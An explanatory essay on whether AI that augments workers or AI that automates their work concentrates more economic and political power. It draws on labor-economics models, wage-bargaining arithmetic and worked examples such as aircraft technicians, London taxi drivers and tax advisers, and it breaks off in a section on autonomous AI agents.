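# Whether augmenting workers or automating them concentrates more power

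## What augmentation, automation and power mean

Employers can use artificial intelligence (AI) to help people do their work, which economists call augmentation, or to do the work in their place, which they call automation. Many economists think the choice affects power as well as jobs. In their view, augmentation spreads income and bargaining power, while automation concentrates both in the hands of owners and managers. In a well-known version of this argument, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warns of a "Turing Trap", in which AI built to imitate people deprives them of leverage. Other economists reply that augmentation can favor workers who are already ahead, or that the outcome doesn't depend simply on whether AI augments or automates work. Power concentration means that fewer people gain more control over income, workplace decisions or government.

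Aircraft maintenance shows how the same AI capability could be used to automate work or to augment workers. About 161,000 people in the United States had jobs repairing aircraft and their electronics in 2024, at a median pay of $79,000, and technicians without federal certification have to work under someone who has it. Suppose an AI system can diagnose a plane's faults from photographs, sensor readings and past repairs. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine two ways an airline might use it. The airline could put cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on an untrained recruit's hard hat and have the software direct every step, so that the recruit supplies only eyes and hands. Or it could give the software to trained technicians, who would upload their readings, get suggestions for tests and repairs, and leave the paperwork to the software.

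If the airline can use untrained recruits, it has no reason to keep paying $79,000 for skill it no longer needs. Acemoglu and his coauthors expect technicians' pay to fall even if the airline hires more of them. Trained technicians with the software can take on harder faults and learn faster. But the benefit is uneven even here, because novices can now do some work that only veterans could do before, and veterans may not welcome the competition.

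### Tasks, tools and the demand for labor

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation means that a machine or program takes over a task that people performed. In the recruit's case, software takes over the diagnosis but a person still turns the screws, so a job can remain after its most valuable task is automated. Augmentation leaves the task with the worker and makes them more productive, or able to do more.

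Which task a machine takes over matters a good deal, because tasks differ in the expertise they require. Expertise is the know-how a task requires, and it commands a price only while it is scarce. School crossing guards in the United States typically earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, although both jobs involve preventing collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the crossing guard's job in one to three days, whereas a controller needs years of classroom training followed by thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Software that let a crossing guard do a controller's job would eliminate most of that difference in pay, even though a person would still be doing the job.

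A technology complements labor if more of the technology raises demand for labor, and substitutes for labor if more of it lowers that demand. A tool can augment workers and still substitute for them. Suppose a tool lets each technician inspect twice as many planes in a week. If airlines respond to cheaper inspections by ordering 50% more of them, the industry needs 25% fewer technicians. If they order three times as many, it needs 50% more technicians. The tool augments technicians in both cases, but substitutes for them in the first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study of American payroll records, likewise note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending among other things on how strongly demand for its output responds. They have also stopped describing some uses of AI as "augmentative", a label that came from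 a classification of chatbot conversations. They now write "complementary", because growth theorists already use "labor-augmenting" for something else.

### Why "labor-augmenting" does not mean good for labor

In growth theory a labor-augmenting technology is one that works as if the economy had more workers. The usual starting point is a production function, an equation for how much output an economy gets from its capital K (machines, buildings, software) and its labor L. In the version with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, it reads

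Y = [a(AK)^r + (1 − a)(BL)^r]^(1/r), where r = (ε − 1)/ε.

A is the efficiency of capital, B is the efficiency of labor, and a is a fixed weight between zero and one. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily firms substitute capital for labor. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms raise capital per worker by ε percent. A labor-augmenting technology is one that raises B.

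If competition sets pay equal to what an extra worker adds to output, the income of labor divided by the income of capital equals ((1 − a)/a) × (BL/AK)^r. When ε is below one, r is negative, so a rise in B, the efficiency of labor, lowers this ratio and therefore the labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. This happens because an elasticity below one means capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other, and a rise in B acts like adding workers without adding machines. Pay per unit of effective labor then falls by more than enough to offset the rise in effective labor relative to output.

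Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018) derives both effects for an economy with fixed stocks of capital and labor. If s is capital's share of income and ε is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, a 1 percent rise in labor-augmenting productivity, B, changes the wage by 1 − s/ε percent and the labor share by s(1 − 1/ε) percent. With s at 0.35 and ε at 0.7, the wage rises by 0.5 percent and output by 0.65 percent. Workers earn more, but capital owners' income grows faster, so the labor share falls by 0.15 percent of its initial value.

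These effects therefore depend heavily on ε. Acemoglu and Restrepo put most of the evidence between 0.5 and 1, and they treat a fall in the wage as unrealistic in that range. Some cross-country estimates are above 1, which would reverse the effect on the labor share. But Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found that the average of 0.9 was greatly inflated by publication bias, cross-country data and equations that left out how firms choose their capital. Without those problems the mean is 0.3. At that value, and with the same capital share, the formula gives a wage fall of about 0.17 percent for each 1 percent gain in labor's efficiency. The possibility of a falling wage may therefore deserve more attention than Acemoglu and Restrepo gave it.

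All of this holds while the stock of capital is fixed. If firms can add machines at an unchanged cost, they will do so until each unit of effective labor has as much equipment as before. The wage then rises in proportion to B, and the labor share returns to its earlier level. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) make the same assumption about capital in *Tasks at work*, a handbook chapter, but find a different problem. A tool that makes one group of workers better at its current tasks also makes the output of those tasks more plentiful and cheaper. If a better hammer lets carpenters produce more but customers do not want much more carpentry, its price can fall faster than the carpenters' output rises. The gain then goes mostly to other workers, whose output has become relatively scarce. *Tasks at work* warns against calling everything that works alongside labor "augmenting technology".

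Automation has a more definite effect on the labor share. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, moving a task from people to machines lowers that share whatever the value of ε, because production needs less labor. Wages can still rise or fall, since the savings also raise output, which increases demand for labor in the remaining tasks. There is thus some theoretical basis for preferring augmentation to automation, but even in theory, augmentation may not raise the pay of the people who get the tool.

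### Where power can concentrate

Wages and income shares measure only part of power, and people arguing about AI often switch from one kind of power to another. It helps to distinguish four places where power can be held.

A worker's or employer's bargaining power is their ability to claim part of the value a job creates. Economists often measure the employer's power by the markdown, the percentage by which pay falls short of what the worker adds to the firm's revenue. Markdowns are large where it is hard for workers to leave, a situation economists call monopsony.

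The skill premium and the 90–10 gap both measure inequality among workers. The skill premium is often the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates. The 90–10 gap compares the wage that is higher than 90 percent of all wages with the wage that is higher than only 10 percent. Measures of inequality do not always move in the same direction. In the studies that Acemoglu and colleagues review in their handbook chapter, the college premium rose in Sweden while the overall spread of wages narrowed.

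Between labor and the owners of capital, the measure is the labor share.

Political power concentrates when government answers to fewer people. One way to measure this is to compare how much a proposal's chance of becoming law rises when middle-income people support it with how much it rises when the rich support it. Many things besides technology affect the results, so a workplace tool's effect on politics is much harder to trace than its effect on pay.

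A single tool can push these measures in opposite directions. If AI lets an airline's novice technicians do what veterans do, pay inequality among technicians falls, but the airline gains power over each of them because it can replace any veteran more easily. A claim that some use of AI concentrates power is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where that power is concentrated.

### How a tool enters the wage bargain

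A simple formula for how a worker and an employer divide the value of a job brings the pieces together:

w = o + β(y − o − f).

Here w is the wage and y is the output the worker produces. Each side has an outside option, which is what it would get if the two parted. The worker's is o, such as the pay at another airline. The employer's is f, the profit it could make by hiring someone else or installing a machine. Neither side will accept less than its outside option, so they divide only the surplus, y − o − f, and the worker gets a fraction β of it. Union contracts and other rules can raise β. The part of the wage above o is called a rent.

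Suppose an airline technician produces 100, in thousands of dollars a year, and could earn 40 elsewhere, while the airline could make 20 without the technician. The surplus is 40, and with β at 0.5 the wage is 60. The table shows the same job as y and f change.

| Situation | y | o | f | Wage | Left for the employer | Wage as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
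| Tool raises output | 120 | 40 | 20 | 70 | 50 | 58% |
| Tool raises output and makes the worker easy to replace | 120 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 42% |
| Automation pressure alone | 100 | 40 | 55 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 42.5% |

If the tool only raises output, the technician and the airline each gain 10. If it also lets the airline get similar work from a recruit or a machine, the wage drops to 50, 10 less than the technician earned without the tool. The technician is still working and produces more than before, so this is augmentation by any ordinary definition. With o unchanged, the wage changes by β times the difference between the rise in y and the rise in f. A tool that adds 20 to output therefore leaves the technician worse off if it adds more than 20 to the airline's fallback.

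Tools also change o. If practice with the software makes the technician more attractive to other airlines and o rises from 40 to 50, the wage is 75 with the tool that raises y to 120 and leaves f at 20. If instead the software makes technicians easy to replace, and every airline adopts it and cuts their pay, o falls too. With y at 120, f at 60 and o at 30, the wage is 45.

In the last row of the table, the airline has acquired a machine it could use but has not automated anything, and the wage still falls almost to the technician's outside option. Acemoglu and colleagues note in their paper on pro-worker AI that firms can also use automation just to weaken workers' bargaining power, which raises profits without adding to output. Once f passes 60 in this job, no wage is acceptable to both sides, and the airline replaces the technician.

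A tool can change y, o and f together, so labelling it automation or augmentation does not determine the result. Word processors automated part of a screenwriter's work, and screenwriters welcomed them because they saved hours without giving studios a cheaper source of stories. AI that drafts the stories is also automation, but resistance to it contributed to the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike.

Some evidence suggests that the employer's fallback holds wages down. *Robots or Workers* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) models the American labor market. In the model, a firm with an open position can buy a robot if the price is low enough, and otherwise looks for a worker, knowing that it may automate the position later if it finds nobody. When fitted to data from 1985 to 2018, the model matches the fact that the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people swung about 40 times as much as wages did. Without the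 option to automate, the ratio swings only about 9 times as much. This support is indirect, because other things can also keep wages from rising in a boom. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) uses American survey data on pay, and finds that the threat of automation lowers wages even where firms have not adopted the technology, and lowers them more where unions are stronger. The union result fits the formula, because with a higher β, each dollar added to f lowers the wage by more. However, occupations that are easy to automate differ from others in many ways, and comparing them cannot rule out every other explanation for the difference in pay.

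The evidence that a worker's outside option raises wages is weaker, at least when that option is life without a job. With β at 0.5, an extra dollar of o should add 50 cents to the wage. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues) examines four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. Wages rose by less than one cent for each extra dollar of benefit, where the standard bargaining model implies 24 to 48 cents. Even workers with low pay and poor prospects of finding a new job saw no real effect. Offers from rival employers may well matter more than benefits, and they are the better interpretation of o. Many employers also set wages without bargaining, and at those firms a new machine may change who is hired well before it changes what they are paid.

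## The case that automation concentrates power

An employer who can buy a machine that does a worker's job has a better fallback in any dispute over pay. Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap starts from this point about bargaining and ends with a claim about political power. The name refers to a test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, objects to imitation as the main goal of AI research, because he thinks it leads to machines that replace people. His argument has five premises:

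1. Machines that imitate human abilities substitute for the people who have those abilities. (Economic.)
2. Workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power, and more of the gains go to the people who own or design the machines. (Economic.)
3. As people lose economic power, they lose political power too. (Political.)
4. People who have lost both cannot change the arrangement, even if it leaves them with little or nothing. (Political.)
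5. When AI augments people, production still depends on them, so they can insist on a share of the value and a voice in decisions. (Economic as to the share, political as to the voice.)

The economic premises rest partly on a theory of ownership. When a contract cannot cover everything, whoever controls an asset that the work depends on can bargain for a larger share of the proceeds. Brynjolfsson argues that for most of history workers controlled such an asset, because useful knowledge was in their heads. No one person could know enough to run even a medium-sized business, so owners depended on many people, and they could not legally buy a worker's knowledge outright. Once that knowledge is in software, a company can own it, transfer it and gather it in one place.

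Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, but he worries that people no longer needed for production would have little means of stopping a later decision to give them less. He compares this with free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the gains would also compensate workers who lost by it. In his account, the winners gained power and went back on the deal. The comparison supports his doubts about promised compensation. It gives less support to the idea that the losers would be trapped, since he also notes that the resulting anger helped bring back tariffs. But most of those angry voters still did work that employers needed, so the episode is weak evidence about a society in which few people do.

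His main evidence for augmentation is that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. He credits most of this growth to tools that made an hour of labor more valuable, as a bulldozer does for someone who used to dig with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for air travel grew so much that airlines needed more pilots. These are good examples, but the same two centuries also saw a great deal of automation, so we cannot infer from the rise in wages how much augmentation contributed by itself.

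Brynjolfsson also assumes that people and machines are complements whenever AI augments people. But as the aircraft technicians showed, a tool can make workers more productive and still make them easier to replace. His example of Amazon has a similar problem. He writes that Jeff Bezos could have put robot cashiers in ordinary bookstores, but instead built a company that combined people and machines in a new way and created far more value. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. Amazon's software most clearly augmented its customers, who got more choice and better information, and that doesn't show that warehouse workers gained bargaining power.

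### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task model makes the economic premises more precise. In the model, firms divide tasks between people and capital, and new technology changes the division. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a plain-language summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of a shirt company that has to decide whether people or machines will do its design, knitting, processing, accounting and sales. Automation has two opposing effects on demand for labor in this model.

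The displacement effect is that a company needs fewer people for each shirt once a machine takes over the knitting. The productivity effect is that shirts become cheaper, so customers buy more of them or have money left for other things, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken. Wages can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger, but labor's share of income falls in both cases.

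New tasks work in the opposite direction. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both the demand for labor and the labor share. The internet probably reduced the need for corporate librarians, but it also created work for web designers and search engine optimizers. Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation relies heavily on this effect. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and all the clay pots and horse-drawn carts they wanted, but nothing like modern living standards or health. Most of the value created since then came from new goods, and making them created new tasks. About 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

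The average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker. If every task takes the same fixed fraction of spending, the labor share equals the fraction of tasks people do. If automation lowered that fraction from 0.65 to 0.60, for example, the average wage would rise only if output per worker grew by more than 8.3 percent (0.65 / 0.60 ≈ 1.083).

| Situation | Output per worker | Labor share | Wage | Owners' income per worker |
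|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 65% | 65.0 | 35.0 |
| Automation, output up 3% | 103 | 60% | 61.8 (down 5%) | 41.2 (up 18%) |
| Automation, output up 8.3% | 108.3 | 60% | 65.0 (no change) | 43.3 (up 24%) |
| Automation, output up 12% | 112 | 60% | 67.2 (up 3%) | 44.8 (up 28%) |
| Output up 12%, new tasks restore the labor share | 112 | 65% | 72.8 (up 12%) | 39.2 (up 12%) |

Machines that take over one task in twenty must be much cheaper than people to raise output by 8.3 percent. If the economy's stock of capital is fixed, the gain in output is roughly the fraction of tasks automated multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of human to machine cost. Machines that do the work at half the cost of people therefore add about 3.5 percent (0.05 × ln 2). To exceed 8.3 percent, they would have to do it for about a fifth of what people cost. Machines only slightly cheaper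 than people are thus worse for wages than much cheaper ones that take over the same tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that displaces many workers for little gain "so-so" automation.

More capital improves the outlook for wages. Automation raises the return on machines, so investors build more of them, and output grows further. In *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo model an economy with two groups of workers. Automating one group's tasks at first depresses that group's wage and also affects the other group's. But once investment has brought the interest rate back to its earlier level, the upward push on wages from higher productivity outweighs these effects. This is a fairly strong reason to doubt that automation must make workers poorer in the long run, although people who lose their occupation at fifty may not work long enough to benefit much.

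In the example, automation raises owners' income from 54 cents to 67 cents for each dollar of wages. The increase is the same whether output grows by 3 percent or 12 percent, because the ratio depends only on the labor share. At 12 percent growth, workers can buy slightly more than before, while owners have 28 percent more to spend on acquiring competitors, lobbying or waiting out a strike.

That shifts some power, but it is far from a Turing Trap. People still do 60 percent of the tasks, and production would stop if they all quit working. The full argument holds only if machines take over many more of the tasks.

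### Rising wages with a falling labor share

More AI can raise wages while lowering labor's share of income, according to a model in Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026). Firms in the model use labor, physical capital and a separate stock of AI capital, and the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. More AI lowers the labor share if σ is above 1, but it lowers the wage only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the weight of physical capital in production. With α at 0.33, that threshold is about 3, so more AI raises the wage and lowers the labor share when σ is between 1 and 3.

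Yango sets σ at 2. If hours and physical capital stay the same, a 10 percent increase in AI capital then raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, so the labor share falls by 1.03 percent of its initial value. Since labor starts with 53 percent of income, these figures imply that all other income rises by about 2.5 percent, roughly seven times as much as wages.

Yango regards a σ above 3 as implausible because it lies outside the range of existing estimates. However, those estimates are based on earlier technology. The Turing Trap in effect predicts that σ will rise as AI gets better at imitating people, so a model that holds σ at 2 leaves out the change that worries Brynjolfsson. Yango does establish that a rising wage would not prove Brynjolfsson wrong, since his concern is leverage, which workers may be losing to owners even while their pay goes up.

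Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that in rich countries a fall in the labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. As in the example above, the wage equals the labor share times output per worker. A lower labor share reduces the wage directly, but it can also raise output, because an economy with plenty of machines wastes some of them if it leaves too many tasks to people. The wage may therefore be highest at some labor share between zero and one. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this wage-maximizing share depends only on capital per unit of labor.

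They then fit a production function to data from twelve industrialized countries and conclude that the labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in all of them. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share raises the wage by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. If the first estimate held for the whole fall from 0.65 to 0.60, the wage would rise by about 21 percent and owners' income by about 50 percent, so the gap between workers and owners would widen even on these very favorable numbers.

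The numerical estimates are probably less reliable than the theorem. The estimated effect depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, and that logarithm changes with the unit of measurement. For an economy with $200 of capital per hour of work, the logarithm is 5.3 if we count in dollars and −1.6 if we count in thousands of dollars. The calculation makes sense only if a dollar of capital and an hour of labor are comparable amounts of input, and there is no obvious reason they should be.

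Autor and Kausik also limit the result to competitive economies in which new technology or investment drives the labor share down. If the share falls because firms use market power to take a larger cut, nothing offsets the loss, and Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall. In the example, a drop in the labor share from 0.65 to 0.60 with no gain in output would cut workers' pay by 7.7 percent. They also warn that if workers own little of the capital, a lower labor share could threaten the stability of democratic governments, even where it raises the average wage.

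*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyzes the extreme case. It assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computers, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not do enough of it. People may still do some of the other work, such as live performance or hospitality.

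Nobody in this economy can earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. That may be a good wage, and Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A small, representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If this raised total output, a competitive economy would already have moved them. So the workers must add at least as much where they are, and competition among employers ensures they are paid what they add.

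The proof holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the people in the zone have to compete with the AGI economy for it, although Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand those supplies. The guarantee also covers only the total. When computers take over the last task that requires a particular skill, people with that skill lose the premium they earned for being scarce.

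Labor's share of income would fall toward zero, and almost all income would go to the owners of computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. Even at the higher figure for brains, eight billion people come to less than 10^28.

Restrepo notes that if half of all workers stopped work today, the economy would collapse, whereas in his AGI economy their absence would hardly matter. This resembles the situation Brynjolfsson fears, except that workers would not be poor. Firms would still compete to hire them, so they would get their wages without needing leverage. But they would need leverage to claim a share of the economy's other income, and they could no longer get it by striking.

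### Cheaper goods and wider ownership

A serious objection to reading so much into income shares is that people can live well on a small share of a very large income if automation makes goods cheap enough. If they also own some of the machines, they receive part of what labor loses.

The argument from cheaper goods has good support in theory. *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that under plausible assumptions new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. Average wages rise if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and the data suggest that they have. This answers the fear that automation will make workers poor, but they could still lose power. The wages in the worked example measure what workers can buy, so they already account for cheaper goods.

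Wider ownership is a better answer, because it would give people a claim on income that does not depend on anyone needing their work. In principle, a fall in labor's share of income would matter little to workers who owned enough stock. Stocks made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000.

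Most of that stock belongs to the richest tenth of households. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that the poorer half of households held 1.1 percent of the total in the first quarter of 2026. Other Federal Reserve figures show that the next 40 percent held 11.6 percent, down from 17.2 percent in 1989. That leaves about 87 percent for the richest tenth. If new capital income followed the same pattern, the poorer half would get about one cent of each extra dollar. These figures overstate the concentration somewhat because they leave out shares that pension plans hold for their members, but including pensions is unlikely to make much difference for households with almost no savings.

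Automation could also make ownership more unequal over time. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds on work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, who link automation to inequality through the return on wealth. When that return rises relative to economic growth, large fortunes grow faster than most people's incomes. But the paper also cites Rognlie, who found that much of the measured rise in capital's share of income came from housing and from markups, the margins firms charge above their costs. Some of the gains attributed to the owners of machines therefore went to landlords and to firms with little competition. Broader ownership of AI companies would not address the landlords' gains.

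Governments could spread ownership directly. Restrepo suggests either funding a universal income from the gains or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing its returns. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which puts its oil profits into a state fund that plausibly benefits most citizens, whereas in many other mineral-rich countries a monarch or a few oligarchs control the wealth. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* argues more generally that the Turing Trap "obscures the possibility of democratic control over the technology", and that critics should question the economic system that concentrates the gains before they blame the goal of imitating people.

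This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks automation must concentrate power whatever governments do, but Brynjolfsson doesn't go that far. He wants governments to stop taxing labor more heavily than capital, which assumes that voters can still win such changes. His political premises concern a later stage, when most voters have nothing that the owners of AI need. Norway was a democracy well before it found oil, so its citizens already had the means to claim the profits, which suggests that the order of events matters. A public stake in AI would probably be easier to win while employers still depend on most of the people asking for it.

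## The case that augmentation can concentrate it more

Brynjolfsson mostly treats workers as one group facing the owners of machines, but workers also compete with each other, and some earn a great deal because their skills are scarce. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) base their reply to him, *The Turing Transformation*, on these differences among workers. If AI automates the scarce, well-paid part of a job, many more people can do the rest of it. "One worker's automation is another's augmentation," they write. A tool that amplifies rare skills can instead leave most workers further behind. They therefore think AI researchers should worry less about whether a system imitates people and more about whose skills it replaces.

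### Automating the scarce part of a job

Agrawal and colleagues adapt a model by Acemoglu in which making a product requires equal amounts of a hard task and an easy task. Anyone can do the easy task, but only skilled workers do the hard one well enough to be worth hiring for it. Everyone has two hours to work, and a skilled worker who spends an hour on each task makes one unit.

Suppose there are four unskilled workers for every skilled one, and anyone can earn 0.25 an hour in self-employment. Without AI, firms hire only the skilled worker, who earns between 0.5 and 1 depending on how well they bargain. The other four earn 0.5 each from two hours of self-employment. Now suppose AI can do the hard task at a cost of 0.4 per unit, so all five workers can spend both hours on the easy task. People learn from doing both tasks, so splitting up the job reduces output. Suppose each worker therefore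 makes 1.4 units instead of 2. After paying 0.56 for the AI, firms have 0.84 left per worker, and if they compete for workers, each worker earns that amount. The unskilled workers gain 68 percent. If the skilled worker used to earn 1, they lose 16 percent, and the five together earn 4.2 instead of 3.

Acemoglu's version has no unskilled workers waiting to enter the occupation. With the same numbers, adopting the AI would simply cut pay from 1 to 0.84, a small-scale Turing Trap. As with the airline's unused machine, the AI could weaken skilled workers' bargaining position even if no firm adopted it. How good automation is for workers in this model therefore depends largely on how many people the hard task kept out of the occupation.

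It also depends on prices. The five workers now make 7 units, up from the 1 that the skilled worker made alone. Unless demand grows as much, the price of what they make will fall and customers will get part of the gain. The price of the AI may matter even more. If only one company sold it, that company could charge about 0.64 per unit instead of 0.4, and the newcomers would be back to earning 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI companies will have enough market power to charge that much.

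Some evidence supports the trade-off between access and pay. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Autor and Thompson, who find that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more workers but lowers its wages, while automating its inexpert tasks does the reverse. Newcomers can still gain when the occupation's wage falls. In the example, pay of 0.84 is a cut for the skilled worker but a raise for the other four.

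### Taxi drivers before and after satellite maps

London's taxi drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets, called the Knowledge, since 1865. Most study for three or four years. Navigation was much harder than driving in this job, and fifteen or twenty years ago nobody else could find their way around London nearly as well. Then phones with satellite maps gave everyone a good route for free.

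The drivers who had passed the test lost bargaining power, because their passengers could now turn to almost anyone with a car. In the wage formula given earlier, this is a rise in f, the fallback of whoever is paying. Agrawal and colleagues report that taxi drivers' pay has fallen. But the study they cite measured the effect of Uber, which brought dispatch by phone as well as navigation, so we can't tell how much of the fall was caused by navigation.

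People who could drive but didn't know the streets gained a new way to earn money. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people were driving for Uber alone. Many of them drive only a few hours a week, so the increase in work was smaller than the increase in drivers. Having this option may also have given people some bargaining power with other employers, since a warehouse worker who could start driving next week is in a stronger position to ask for a raise.

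Drivers have very little leverage with Uber. The company can replace any of them with another driver who has the same maps, and it controls access to the passengers. Agrawal and colleagues count the new drivers as winners, which is reasonable in terms of opportunities to work, but the dispatch company probably gained the most control. That control came from dispatch, though, and free maps without a dominant dispatcher might have spread power more widely.

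Medicine could be a much larger case. In 2021 the United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, with median pay above $200,000, and about 3 million for registered nurses. Agrawal and colleagues argue that diagnosis is the central skill that sets doctors apart, so AI that diagnoses well could lower doctors' pay while letting nurses and pharmacists do more. But the law restricts who may diagnose and prescribe. Nurses would gain little if AI made them capable of work they were still forbidden to do, and doctors have good reason to oppose changing the rules.

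Agrawal and colleagues also point to computers and the internet, which they consider closer to augmentation than automation, and which they say helped highly educated workers most. They acknowledge that many people call the same technologies automation. If the classification is that uncertain, the history can't show that augmentation as such raises inequality. It does support their more modest point that you can't reliably predict who gains from a technology by whether it is labeled augmentation or automation.

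### When the same tool favors the best workers

A tool can favor people who are already ahead even if everyone gets it. Suppose one worker produces and earns $50,000 a year and another $150,000. A tool that makes both 20 percent more productive raises their pay to $60,000 and $180,000. The gap grows from $100,000 to $120,000, but the better-paid worker still gets 75 percent of the total.

Proportional gains don't obviously concentrate power. They leave relative income unchanged, and relative income matters most when people bid for something scarce, such as a house near a good school or a lobbyist's time. But the same tool can widen the relative gap if it has a fixed price. If it costs 12 a year, only the better-paid worker will buy it, and the two will be left with 50 and 168. Some tools may also raise experts' output by a larger percentage than novices'. If the tool adds 10 percent to the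 lower output and 30 percent to the higher, pay rises to 55 and 195, and the better-paid worker's share of their combined pay rises to 78 percent.

*Augmented Human Capital* (2026) finds a pattern like this in Colombia. The estimated payoff to skills that AI amplifies was positive for workers in formal jobs and negative for those in informal ones. It was about zero for workers under 30 and largest for those aged 46 to 65. This evidence is fairly weak, because the estimate for the health sector was about twelve times the estimate for all formal workers, which suggests that the method also picks up differences between sectors that have nothing to do with AI.

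Superstar effects, which the economist Sherwin Rosen described in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), are a stronger reason to worry. They require that customers prefer the best provider and won't accept more of a worse service instead. They also require that one provider can serve many customers at little extra cost, as when a recording lets the best singer reach more people than a concert hall can hold. Small differences in talent can then produce very large differences in income.

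In a hypothetical town, 20,000 people need a tax adviser. Any competent adviser could earn $60,000 in another job, and new advisers enter the business whenever it pays more than that. Every client would pay $50 extra for the best adviser. If each adviser can serve N clients, ordinary advisers charge each client $60,000/N. The best adviser can charge $50 more, and so earns $60,000 + $50 × N. The table shows what happens when better software raises N equally for every adviser.

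| Clients per adviser | Advisers needed | Ordinary fee | Best adviser's fee | Ordinary pay | Best adviser's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | $300 | $350 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | $30 | $80 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 | $3 | $53 | $60,000 (in another job) | $1,060,000 |

The software augments every adviser by the same factor, and people still do the advising. Yet the best adviser's share of all fees rises from about 1 percent to 23 percent and then to 100 percent. Clients also benefit, since they pay $53 for better advice than they used to get for $300. If cheaper advice attracted more clients, more ordinary advisers could stay in business, but their pay wouldn't rise.

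The result depends on the $50 as much as on N. Suppose the software also gives ordinary advisers most of the best adviser's knowledge, so that clients will pay only $5 extra for the best one. With 2,000 clients, the best adviser earns $70,000, the same as before the software. AI could plausibly both enlarge the market one person can serve and shrink the difference between the best and the rest. Whether it creates superstars depends on which effect is larger.

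### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) combines these two effects in one model. In this model, AI with the same level of knowledge can favor either the most or the least knowledgeable people, depending on whether it can work alone.

In the model, each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1. Each piece of work poses a problem with a random difficulty in the same range, and a person who knows enough to solve it produces one unit of output, so someone with knowledge 0.5 solves half of all problems alone. The knowledge is tacit. People learn it by practice and can't easily write it down, so nobody knows who can solve a problem until someone tries.

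Firms respond by letting less knowledgeable people, whom Ide and Talamàs call workers, try every problem first. Workers pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". IESE's *How to understand AI’s potential impact on knowledge jobs* (2024), a summary from the business school where both economists teach, compares them to the associates and partners of a law firm. Each question takes a fraction h of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. A worker with knowledge z needs help with a fraction 1 − z of problems, so the number of workers that one solver can support is

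n(z) = 1/(h(1 − z)).

If h and z are both 0.5, the team has four workers and one solver. If the solver's knowledge is 0.9, the team produces 3.6 units, compared with 2.9 if all five people worked alone.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms can turn computing power into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do, including working alone, working under a solver or being the solver. Non-autonomous agents can only answer people's questions. Ide and Talamàs mention the payments company Klarna, which automated the work of more than 700 customer service agents, as an example of autonomous AI. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, is closer to non-autonomous AI.

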